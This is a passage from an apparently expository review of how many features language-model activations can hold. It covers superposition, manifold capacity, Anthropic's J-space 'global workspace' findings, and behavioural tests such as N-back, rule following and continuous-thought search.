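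The ratio also depends heavily on a few large variances. If one direction has as much variance as the other 4,095 together, the ratio falls to about 4, even though the layer still uses every dimension. A direction with high variance may also have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 case study in which 593 of an ordinary SAE's latents clustered around one such direction. Replacing the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the output.

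Features are not necessarily easier to read when activity has a higher dimension. Shi and colleagues compare two studies of biological neurons that respond to combinations of variables. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that this mixing increases the dimension of the activity and helps linear readouts classify combinations. Orhan and Ma (2015) found that, in a particular model of mixing, it made the original stimuli harder to recover.

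### Manifold capacity

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018) extended Cover's result from single points to whole categories in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. A manifold here is the set of all activation vectors that one category can produce, such as the vectors for every photograph of a dog. The researcher assigns each category to one of two groups at random and tests whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. Manifold capacity is the largest number of categories per dimension for which such a boundary usually exists.

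For single points the capacity is 2, as in Cover's result. It is lower for categories that vary internally, because the boundary must put every member of a category on the same side. In the extreme case, each category extends without limit along D directions. The boundary has to run parallel to all of them, so P categories use up PD of the d dimensions. The other d − PD dimensions can separate twice as many points as there are dimensions, which gives

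P = 2(d − PD), or P = 2d/(1 + 2D)

With d = 4,096, a layer could separate 8,192 single points but only about 390 categories that each vary without limit in ten directions. Real categories have a limited size, so the number a layer can separate lies between these extremes. Chung and colleagues give a formula for this number based on the effective radius and dimension of each category's manifold.

This measure is closest to m. It counts how many alternatives a layer can distinguish when each input belongs to exactly one of them, so k is 1. It is stricter than a set of ordinary probes because the layer has to support arbitrary groupings of the categories, not just "dog or not dog".

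### How many directions would fit

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates m from the directions. The method assumes that features overlap about as much as the vectors for unrelated tokens in a model's embedding matrix, which supplies each token's initial vector. It sets the permitted overlap at the average cosine similarity between tokens plus two standard deviations, which is 0.0645 in Llama 2 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096.

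With a proven constant, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula allows only about eight directions at that overlap, and a constant fitted to random vectors raises this to 277. The model has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concluded that training arranges directions much more efficiently than chance. He then used an optimiser to push up to 32,000 vectors apart and fitted a new formula to the overlaps it reached. In this formula, the overlap depends on the number of directions per dimension. For Llama 2 7B, it gives an upper bound of about 40 million directions, of which the model needs about 64,000 to read and write tokens.

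The comparison between token vectors and random vectors doesn't show that training packs directions more tightly than chance. Both formulas limit the largest overlap between any two directions, but the estimate from the embeddings leaves out the most similar few percent of pairs. By that looser standard, 32,000 random directions would have an overlap of only 0.031, well within the limit.

The figure of 40 million is also an extrapolation far beyond the largest set of vectors in the experiment. A simpler version of the formula, which fits the same data nearly as well, gives about 2.2 billion for the same model. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable because small changes in the permitted overlap shift them by orders of magnitude, and recommends using them only to compare models. For some models, mostly ones that use the same matrix to read and write tokens, the permitted overlap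 is above 0.2 and the formula gives meaningless numbers such as 2 × 10²⁰.

Even an accurate figure would be only an upper bound on m, because a model may not use every direction it has room for, and we could infer little about k from that figure.

### What uneven overlap measures

Borobia and colleagues measured excess interference in released dictionaries. This quantity is also calculated from the feature directions alone, but it takes the number of directions as given. It depends entirely on how unevenly the features share the layer, as measured by their leverages.

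For the best linear readout, the total squared interference is the sum of 1/h over all features, minus m, where h is a feature's leverage and m is the number of features. The three colours in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3, so their total interference is 1.5, which is the minimum. If red had a dimension to itself while green and blue shared the other as an opposite pair, the leverages would be 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the total would be 2, a third above the minimum. This arrangement would still be better if red mattered most, so excess interference isn't necessarily a fault.

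The excess varies more with depth than with dictionary size. In SAEs for Qwen3-8B, an open model with a width of 4,096, it was 20% at layer 17 and under 2% at the last layer. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, it stayed near 7% as the dictionary grew from 5 to 85 times the layer's width. A latent that is never active still affects the result, because the calculation uses only the directions.

This ratio does not estimate d, m or k. Only the worst-case failure points that the researchers derived from the same leverages are relevant to k.

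### Readable, identified and used

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about features, and three of them matter most for counting features. A feature is readable if a specified readout recovers its value, which is what a probe tests. It is correctly identified if the researcher has found the direction along which the network stores it, apart from sign and scale. It is causally used if changing it changes the model's behaviour as the claim predicts.

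A successful probe can point in a different direction from the one that stores the feature. In the earlier example, cat is stored at (1, 0) and happy at (1, 1), and the probe for cat is (1, −1). That vector equals two units of cat minus one unit of happy. If a researcher adds it to an activation vector to make the text more about cats, the text also becomes less happy. To change cat alone, the researcher has to add (1, 0).

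Testing whether a feature causally affects the network's output requires an intervention. The researcher changes the feature's strength, leaves the others as they are, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers commonly do this by replacing the feature's value with its value from a second input that differs only in the property the feature represents. An equally large change along an unrelated direction should not have the same effect.

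Intervening on a network can show that it hardly relies on the neurons where a probe found a feature. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text. Switching one off raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may still use the information that a text is French, since other neurons could carry it.

Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested several features together in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had established which properties of the sentence mattered, and the researchers found a direction for each value of a property by averaging the activations for sentences with that value. When they rebuilt the activations from these directions, the model still did the task. Removing the directions disrupted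 its performance, and editing two of them had about the same effect as inserting the activation from an altered sentence. This is good evidence that the model uses these properties, but the researchers studied only one task and didn't increase the number of properties until something failed.

To support a value of k, an experiment would have to repeat such interventions with increasing numbers of active features. At each number, changing any one active feature should change the behaviour that depends on it without affecting the behaviour that depends on the others. Probes could stay accurate after the interventions stop working this way, if the later layers read the features less precisely than the probes do. The interventions could also keep working after the probes fail, if the model reads its features nonlinearly.

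## How many concepts are available for report and reasoning

A model can use a feature for one task without making it available for others. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right column, so its activations must track the character count. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this count normally stays outside a small set of representations that the model relies on for reporting and multi-step reasoning. The count enters the set when answering a question requires it. This set could hold far fewer concepts at one time than k, the number of active features.

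### The Jacobian lens

The study looks for activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. A small change to an activation vector x passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vectors at the same position and every later one. Because the change is small, its effect is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.

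Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians over token positions, present and future outputs, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, which gives one d × d matrix J per layer. They multiply J by W, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, to get WJ, which has one row per token. Each row, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in that layer's activation space. The inner product of x with the row for "spider" estimates how strongly x pushes the model towards "spider" in a typical context.

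The averaging shrinks effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose moving x along some direction raises the score of "French" by 0.2 in all 1,000 samples, but raises the score of "baguette" by 2 in only ten of them. The average effects are 0.2 and 0.02, so the lens associates the direction mainly with "French".

The words it finds often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it gives a high reading for "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

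An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to x, as if every layer used the same directions as the final layer. The two lenses agree in the final layers, but the logit lens produces mostly noise in earlier layers.

### Counting the active directions

The J-lens vectors of a layer form a dictionary whose size m is the vocabulary size. Unlike the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it comes from the model's outputs. It has more entries than the layer has dimensions, so many different combinations of entries can produce the same activation.

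Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, each scaled by a nonnegative number. An activation's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set, which they approximate with a step-by-step search. They have to set a maximum number of J-lens vectors, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". As with an SAE's L0, setting the maximum too high would make it possible to reproduce nearly any activation. They usually allow up to 25, but use 16 or 10 in some experiments.

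The figure of 25 comes from a measurement called occupancy. Measuring it involves adding J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation one at a time, and doing the same with an equally large set of random directions. Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors added before the next one improves the reconstruction by less than the next random direction does. It is near zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a median of about 25 in the middle layers, though it varies with the text. With that many vectors, the J-lens set explains at most 10% more of the variance than the random set does.

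This stopping rule is less arbitrary than an L0 fixed before training, but it can't detect weak concepts. Claude's width and vocabulary are unpublished, so this example assumes a layer 4,096 wide and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the control's random directions are also chosen for the best match, the first explains about 0.5% of a vector's squared length by chance, and the twenty-fifth about 0.3%. A hundred concepts that each contributed 0.1% would make up a tenth of the squared length, but the rule would miss most of them.

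*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that the 10% is the share of variance from the few J-lens vectors active at one time, not the share of the layer's dimensions that the J-space occupies. In the middle layers, the J-lens vectors together spread over most of the dimensions.

The researchers also projected the direction of each SAE latent through the lens and measured the share of latents whose scores concentrated on a few tokens. They excluded latents that mainly promote the next token. At the layer with the highest share, about 15% of latents passed. Many of those that failed tracked details such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. In the later middle layers, the latents that passed were also active less often than average, so they make up an even smaller share of the latents active on a typical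 token.

### Unrelated words and related words

Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, after the model read only the word "shark", the lens also gave high readings for "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

To compare related words with unrelated ones, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were present at any one comma. These were mostly the latest ones, and the number didn't grow as the list continued. At a single layer about three quarters of the way through the network, one or two were present.

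When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words that hadn't appeared yet. Because the model couldn't have been remembering words it hadn't read, the researchers conclude that it was representing the category, and that the lens displayed the category as a collection of its members. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed present throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next.

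Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as holding a few dozen concepts at a time. The list results suggest that a few dozen is the number of vectors, and that the number of unrelated concepts is several times smaller.

Six isn't necessarily the maximum. The experiment records which words remain in the J-space as the model processes a list. Keeping "shark" active at every later comma is of little use, because attention can retrieve the word from the position where it appeared if a question about the list follows. Measuring a limit would require a task that the model can't do unless several unrelated concepts are active in the same vector.

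### Two tasks at once

Another experiment comes closer to this by giving the model two things to do silently. The model had to copy a fixed sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits and either concentrating on farm animals or working out 3² − 2. The researchers applied the lens to the tokens it was copying.

Fruits and animals often appeared at the same token. When one was among the top ten readings, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that took the two readings from separate prompts. The two concepts therefore barely competed. Fruit and the arithmetic answer appeared together in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. In one example, fruit was active at the fragment "ook" of "crookedly" and the answer at "on".

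When arithmetic was the only silent task, the answer reached the top five readings somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept. The model can thus hold two concepts in one vector more easily than a concept and a calculation. The overall drop is moderate because the model can use different tokens for different tasks.

Two readings of the same word, however, compete strongly. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names and placed the blend in ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The part of the activation outside the J-space also did this, but more slowly,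 so the competition isn't confined to the J-space.

### Different layers hold different steps

The J-space has recognisable contents only between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise. In the last few layers, the lens mainly finds the token the model is about to produce. Several measurements change near the same two depths, including how long a concept stays at the top of the readings across tokens. Most of these measurements use the lens itself, but the abrupt choice between two countries can also be seen without the lens.

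Depth lets a model go through more concepts than it has active at any one layer. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", its top reading was 21 about 71% of the way through its layers, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Depth also explains why the word lists showed six unrelated words across all the middle layers but only one or two in any single layer.

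### What the small component does

The J-space could be a by-product of computations elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve it. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped one part at a time for the matching part of another concept's representation.

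They did this in two tasks. In the report task, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the reasoning task, it had to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question. The last two columns show how often the swapped-in item reached the model's top five outputs, and how often the answer changed to match the swapped-in concept.

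| What the researchers swapped | Share of variance | Report | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | – | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 6–7% in the report task, 10–15% in the reasoning task | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | everything else | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers prevented the swapped remainder from changing the concept's J-space coordinates in other layers (last row), it lost nearly all of its effect. In these two tasks, the model therefore relies mostly on a small share of the variance.

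The model can also use the same vector to answer different kinds of question, though less reliably. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps nearly always worked, but number swaps never worked at normal strength. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words don't match the directions it uses.

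Routine tasks were much less sensitive to changes in the J-space. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" there while the model processed a Spanish passage made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, after a swap that moved character counts in the forties to the sixties, the model reported a 46-character line as having 65 characters but still broke its lines in the same place.

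This complicates using probes to count usable features. In another test, a past-tense sentence moved a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The probe could detect the tense, and the model continued such sentences in the right tense, but the concept wasn't in the J-space.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, across a range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just block the next word. A wider range of layers made the ablation stronger.

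On questions with an unstated intermediate step, accuracy fell from almost perfect to near zero under the heaviest ablation. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less. The researchers also ran fourteen tasks:

- Scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammatical judgements, picking the odd one out and finding answers in a passage.
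- Scores fell well below those of the smaller, intact Claude Haiku 4.5 on summarising, translation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, trivia questions and multi-step reasoning.
- On school-level maths problems, the model coped much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

The maths result fits the idea that the J-space stores intermediate results, because written steps give the model somewhere else to keep them. The division between automatic tasks and reasoning is less clear. The ablation hurt performance on trivia questions, which mostly need a single fact, but not on multiple-choice questions about facts. Having to produce an answer rather than choose one may matter as much as the number of reasoning steps. The ablation could also remove words that the model needs a little later, because J-lens vectors promote future words by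 construction and the exemption protects only likely next tokens.

### Concepts that the lens can't name

Gurnee and colleagues say the main limitation is that the lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and "photosynthesis" at best as the fragment "phot". The count of 25 could therefore be too high or too low, since some concepts take up several vectors and others have none.

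The researchers tried two extensions. For about 12,700 common words, they averaged the activations from passages that stop just before the word would appear, then adjusted the averages to make the words easier to tell apart. On reasoning questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, these vectors worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens got much worse as the concepts got longer. However, the method sometimes skips the intermediate concept and gives the answer instead.

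The other extension trains a model to describe an activation in short phrases. In Haiku 4.5, these descriptions explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the directions. The rescaling prevents a direct comparison with the J-lens's 10%, but the result makes it plausible that the single-token vectors miss much of what the model could put into words. Many of the phrases were just predictions of upcoming text, so the 31% includes more than concepts available for reasoning.

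The lens also treats the J-space as an unordered collection. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, which is the binding problem again. The researchers can't interpret some readings, and the early layers may look empty only because an averaged linear map works badly so far from the output. The paper doesn't explain how a concept gets into the J-space, so it can't explain what sets the limit.

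### Tests on open models

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's closed models, but the company released code for the lens, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model for a commentary that Anthropic invited. His commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

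*J-Space* describes a smaller test on Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" appeared in the J-lens readings at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, the readings shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". "Spider" didn't appear in the logit lens readings until after layer 26. Here too, the J-lens detected an unstated concept at an earlier layer than the older logit lens did, but one prompt on a small model can't test the occupancy figure or the ablations.

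### Is the limit like the human one?

The paper takes its framework from global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes in the human brain share information through a workspace of limited capacity. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, compare the two limits in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Their exchanges with Anthropic's team prompted some of the paper's experiments, so the commentary isn't a fully independent check.

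Dehaene and Naccache initially thought the J-space's capacity seemed high, since 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. They suspected the technique inflated the number, because several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. The J-space might then be better described as holding a single overall context than dozens of independent contents. Anthropic's later list experiments supported this suspicion. Dehaene and Naccache accept the results as evidence of a limited capacity, but note that doing two tasks at once reduced performance only moderately, and consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

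The human figure also depends on what is being counted. In workspace theory, the workspace handles one representation at a time, while three or four is an estimate for working memory. The model's one or two unrelated words per layer is close to the first figure, and its six across layers is somewhat above the second. Neither match means much, because a transformer can retrieve earlier activations through attention, whereas a person who loses an item from working memory may be unable to get it back. Gurnee and colleagues also note this difference.

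A test that came out of these exchanges varies how long a model must maintain a connection between two words. The first word of each sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of unrelated words in between varies. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. The test doesn't show how large the limit is, because it changes the distance between two words and not the number of pairs the model must keep track of.

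## How behaviour degrades as more must be held

A model pushed past its capacity limit should eventually give wrong answers. Researchers look for this limit by giving a model more and more values, letters or rules to keep track of and recording when it starts to make mistakes. But most of these tests spread the items across the whole context. A list of 100 rules takes up hundreds of tokens, each with its own vectors, and attention can fetch a single rule when the model needs it. A model that fails such a test may have fetched the wrong item, even if its vectors all had room for more active features.

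### Values that keep changing

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model asked for the latest reading should answer 125, but the two older readings make it harder to retrieve. Psychologists call this proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested it with long lists in which the same keys kept receiving new values, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock". The model then had to give the latest value of each key.

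In the main experiment, each of 46 keys received between 3 and 400 updates to its value, in shuffled order. The models ranged from 0.6 billion parameters to more than 600 billion. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized models answered perfectly with three updates per key, and all but one scored 0% with 400. A steady fall from 100% to 0% over that range would be about 14 points per doubling. The largest models were still fairly accurate at 400.

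The errors also changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the latest. With more updates, wrong answers came from much earlier in the list. With the most updates, models often gave one of the first few values for the key, or a value that had never appeared.

More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept all 46 keys and their updates in the text and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Accuracy fell in much the same way. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost always right when reporting two keys but less than 5% right when reporting all 46. Text length alone therefore can't explain the decline. But the test doesn't necessarily increase k when it increases the number of retrievals, because the model writes its answers one after another and doesn't need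 the value for "visual art" in the same vector while it writes the value for "tools".

Across 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. Size and context window length together explained only 26% of the differences between models. Larger models usually have wider layers, but they also have more layers and more attention heads, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of this analysis because most of those models' runs took too long.

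They argue that a single limited resource causes all these declines. Longer values used it up fastest. With 20 updates per key, lengthening each value from one word to ten reduced every model's accuracy to below 40%. Telling the models to ignore the older values helped only slightly. However, when the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped to nearly zero. The shape of the curve depends on how the list is arranged, so it's hard to infer a fixed capacity from it.

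### Finding a letter and using it

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model fetched the wrong item or fetched the right one and misused it. To find out, Gong (2026) looked inside 15 models using a standard psychological test called N-back, in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. The model reads a stream of letters and labels each one according to whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. With N = 2, the last letter of "k t r t" is a match, but the last letter of "t k r t" is a near miss, called a lure, because the earlier "t" is three positions back.

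The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Gong measured how well each model told matches from non-matches using d′, the distance between its responses to the two divided by their spread. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures that were off by one position, but only 4% of other non-matches.

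A poor score can also mean that the model is doing a different task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) attributes part of the gap between weak and strong models on N-back to how well they understand the task and stick to it. Gong checked for this by finding the N that best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting N differed from the requested one in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them small models with N at 4 or more.

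The lure errors have two rival explanations. According to the precision account, attention can't focus sharply enough on the target, so the model reads a neighbouring letter instead. According to the interference account, attention finds the target, but the content of other letters also affects the decision.

The missed matches favour interference over imprecision, because the five attention heads that mattered most for the task attended away from the target on only 7% to 16% of them. When models accepted a lure, these heads usually did attend to a neighbour of the target, but that isn't necessarily imprecision, since they search for the current letter and on those trials it is at the lure. To reject the lure, the model has to detect that the letter is at the wrong distance, and its activations contained that information. At N = 2, a linear probe on the vector at the current letter ranked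 matches above lures almost every time, while the models' own answers did so 63% of the time (chance is 50%).

Gong then compared two interventions. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the letter information from every earlier item except the target raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. With the letter information reduced, the largest model scored better at N = 3 than it normally did at N = 2. This method can't be used as a fix, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target.

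The comparison is imperfect because heads that search by letter should also attend less to a lure whose letter has been blurred. The second intervention therefore probably changes both where the heads attend and what information they retrieve. The missed matches and the probe don't have this problem, and together the three results are good evidence for interference.

Gong's explanation resembles interference between feature directions, since many heads write information about other letters into one vector, where it interferes with reading out the answer. But the vector hasn't reached its capacity, since a linear probe can still read the right answer from it. The later layers use that information poorly. N also sets how far back the model has to look, not how many letters must be active together, so the test can't be used to estimate k.

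Small transformers trained only on N-back don't always get worse as N grows. A model with one attention layer and no residual stream did, with d′ falling from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Models with two layers and a residual stream had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N when they learned their own position codes. Their first layer can copy the letter from N positions back into the current vector, leaving only two letters to compare. Gong concludes that imprecise attention limits a single layer but not deeper models. The pretrained models have at least six layers, so their trouble with N-back comes from what they learned rather than a lack of space for two letters.

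### Following many rules at once

Instructions are harder to count than letters, because "write in French" and "use fewer than 200 words" differ in difficulty and can interfere with each other. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids both problems by making every instruction a word replacement, such as "lake → stone". The model had to copy a meaningless stream of nouns and apply all the rules on its list. No rule affected another, and a program could check every word.

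The study used 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with up to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. Kutomanov fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that GPT-4o mini could hold 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text had to be replaced, the estimate was 18 or 19 rules.

The calculation behind these figures starts from an easy case, the beginning of a short text, and subtracts an amount for each rule. In practice, the model could fail with far fewer rules. With eight rules, it got about half of the replacements right when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, but nearly all of them right when the text contained 64 different words, even though that text was longer.

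The number of rules mattered much less than how often the model had to apply them. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, which would reduce 95% accuracy to about 92.5%. Going from one rule to 128 divides the odds by about 20, whereas going from very few replacements to replacing every word divides them by roughly 10,000. A rule's position in the list had a smaller effect. The model applied the first eight rules equally well, but its odds of a correct replacement for rules 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first rule.

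As the load grew, the model also began to lose its place in the text. In 995 requests, it skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. Each doubling of the text length multiplied the odds of this by about 11, and denser replacements also made it more likely. The number of rules made no difference once length and density were the same. Kutomanov's plausible but untested explanation is that the model keeps its place by matching the last few words it wrote with the original text, and that replaced words break the match.

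This task has at least two limits, and the second has little to do with remembering rules. Neither limits k, because each replacement needs only one rule. The estimate also covers only one small model, which is now more than two years old.

Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that tested whether 20 models could include up to 500 given words in a business report. Some models stayed almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The words have to fit into one coherent report, so the task itself gets harder as the list grows.

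Extra work can also change which mistakes a model makes. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) mixed sums into sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and then asked who blended whom. When GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also had to solve the sums, they more often gave the plausible reading (the bartender blended the cocktail) instead of the literal one. Four other models made this mistake about as often when told to ignore the sums as when told to solve them, so for those models, having the sums in the text was enough to cause it.

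### Several tasks in one answer

A test of k has to put several things into the same vector. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* by giving models a prompt that mixed examples of several tasks in random order. Some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. The prompt ended with a new sum, such as "91 + 83 →", without indicating which task applied. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%.

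All of these probabilities come from one final activation vector, so it must carry information about several answers. Earlier layers also seem to mix the tasks. For a single task, researchers can extract a "task vector", an activation that makes the model perform the task without examples. When Llama-3 8B was given mixed examples, its task vectors lay between those for the separate tasks, at a point that depended on the proportion of examples for each task. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors also made the model give both answers some probability. But this produced more irrelevant answers than the mixed examples did, so averaging is probably only part of the mechanism.

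Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on up to six tasks at once. Larger models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs. Models failed at some tasks even when given fewer at once. When four tasks asked for the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case, three large models gave the last-letter answers almost no probability.

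The result is weaker evidence about k than it first seems. A weighted average contains each task at only part of its strength, whereas capacity calculations usually assume that every active feature is at full strength. The model also doesn't have to finish all the tasks. Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token, it tends to continue with just one. They also distinguish this "task superposition" from feature superposition, because it describes a model's outputs without reference to the number of dimensions.

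### Several search paths in one vector

Models usually reason by writing out tokens, and each token commits them to one choice. A model with continuous thought feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. That vector could represent several possibilities at once.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning by Superposition* how this could work for a search problem. The model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached from the start. In their construction, the thought after c steps is the sum of the directions of all the points reachable within c steps, scaled to length 1. If there are n such points, each has strength 1/√n.

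A two-layer transformer can update this vector as follows:

1. The first layer copies the start and end of each link into the vector at the token that marks the link.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start it already contains and adds the ends of those links.
3. An MLP removes weak readings and makes the remaining points equally strong.

When the search ends, the model picks the destination with the stronger reading in the last thought. The search needs at most as many steps as the longest distance between two points in the graph. The best known method for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points, though nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

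The construction gives every token its own perpendicular direction, so there is no interference and every point in the graph can be active at once. It stores three separate copies of this space, so the layer's width must be at least three times the vocabulary size. Random overlapping directions would bring back the usual noise, about 0.036 in each reading for a layer of width 768. With 20 reachable points, each would have a strength of 0.22, about six times the noise, but with 200 the strength would be only about twice the noise.

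Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model of width 768 on problems that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them. The same model trained to write out its reasoning solved about 75%, and a 12-layer version solved 83%, where guessing gives 50%. The inner products between its thoughts and the points' directions were higher for reachable points than for unreachable ones. The average attention to different links showed a similar pattern:

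| Links | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From points not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From all reachable points | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| On the best path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first step, the model gave much more attention to reachable links than to unreachable ones. By the fourth, the average reachable link received little more attention than an unreachable one, though links on the best path still received a lot. Some decline in the average is expected, because more links share the attention as the search spreads. But unlike the construction, the trained model clearly doesn't keep all the points equally strong.

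*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which introduced this method, also found signs that the model narrows its options as it reasons. The researchers interrupted the model after one or two thoughts and made it continue in words. In one example, the most likely next point had a probability of 33% after one thought, while a different point had 87% after two. The vector may therefore hold several paths only briefly.

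Zhu and colleagues trained another model on randomly chosen points at the right distance from the start, and it learned a similar search, so the mixture isn't just a result of training on the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, analyses the training of a simplified two-layer transformer on the same kind of problem and explains how mixtures of paths can arise without anyone training for them directly. This supports the idea that small models can learn to hold several paths, but it doesn't show that large language models do so when they reason in ordinary text.

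Continuous thought would suit a proper capacity test, because the experimenter knows which points should be active and the model's next step depends on them. The experimenter could widen the search while keeping the layer's width fixed, and record when the model starts to give wrong answers. The published experiments used one width and short problems that the model nearly always solved, so they didn't reach a limit.

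| Test | What is loaded | Where it is stored | Limit found | Bearing on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing values | Outdated values, and keys to report | Separate tokens in the context | Gradual or sudden decline, depending on the order | Little, since the model needs one value at a time |
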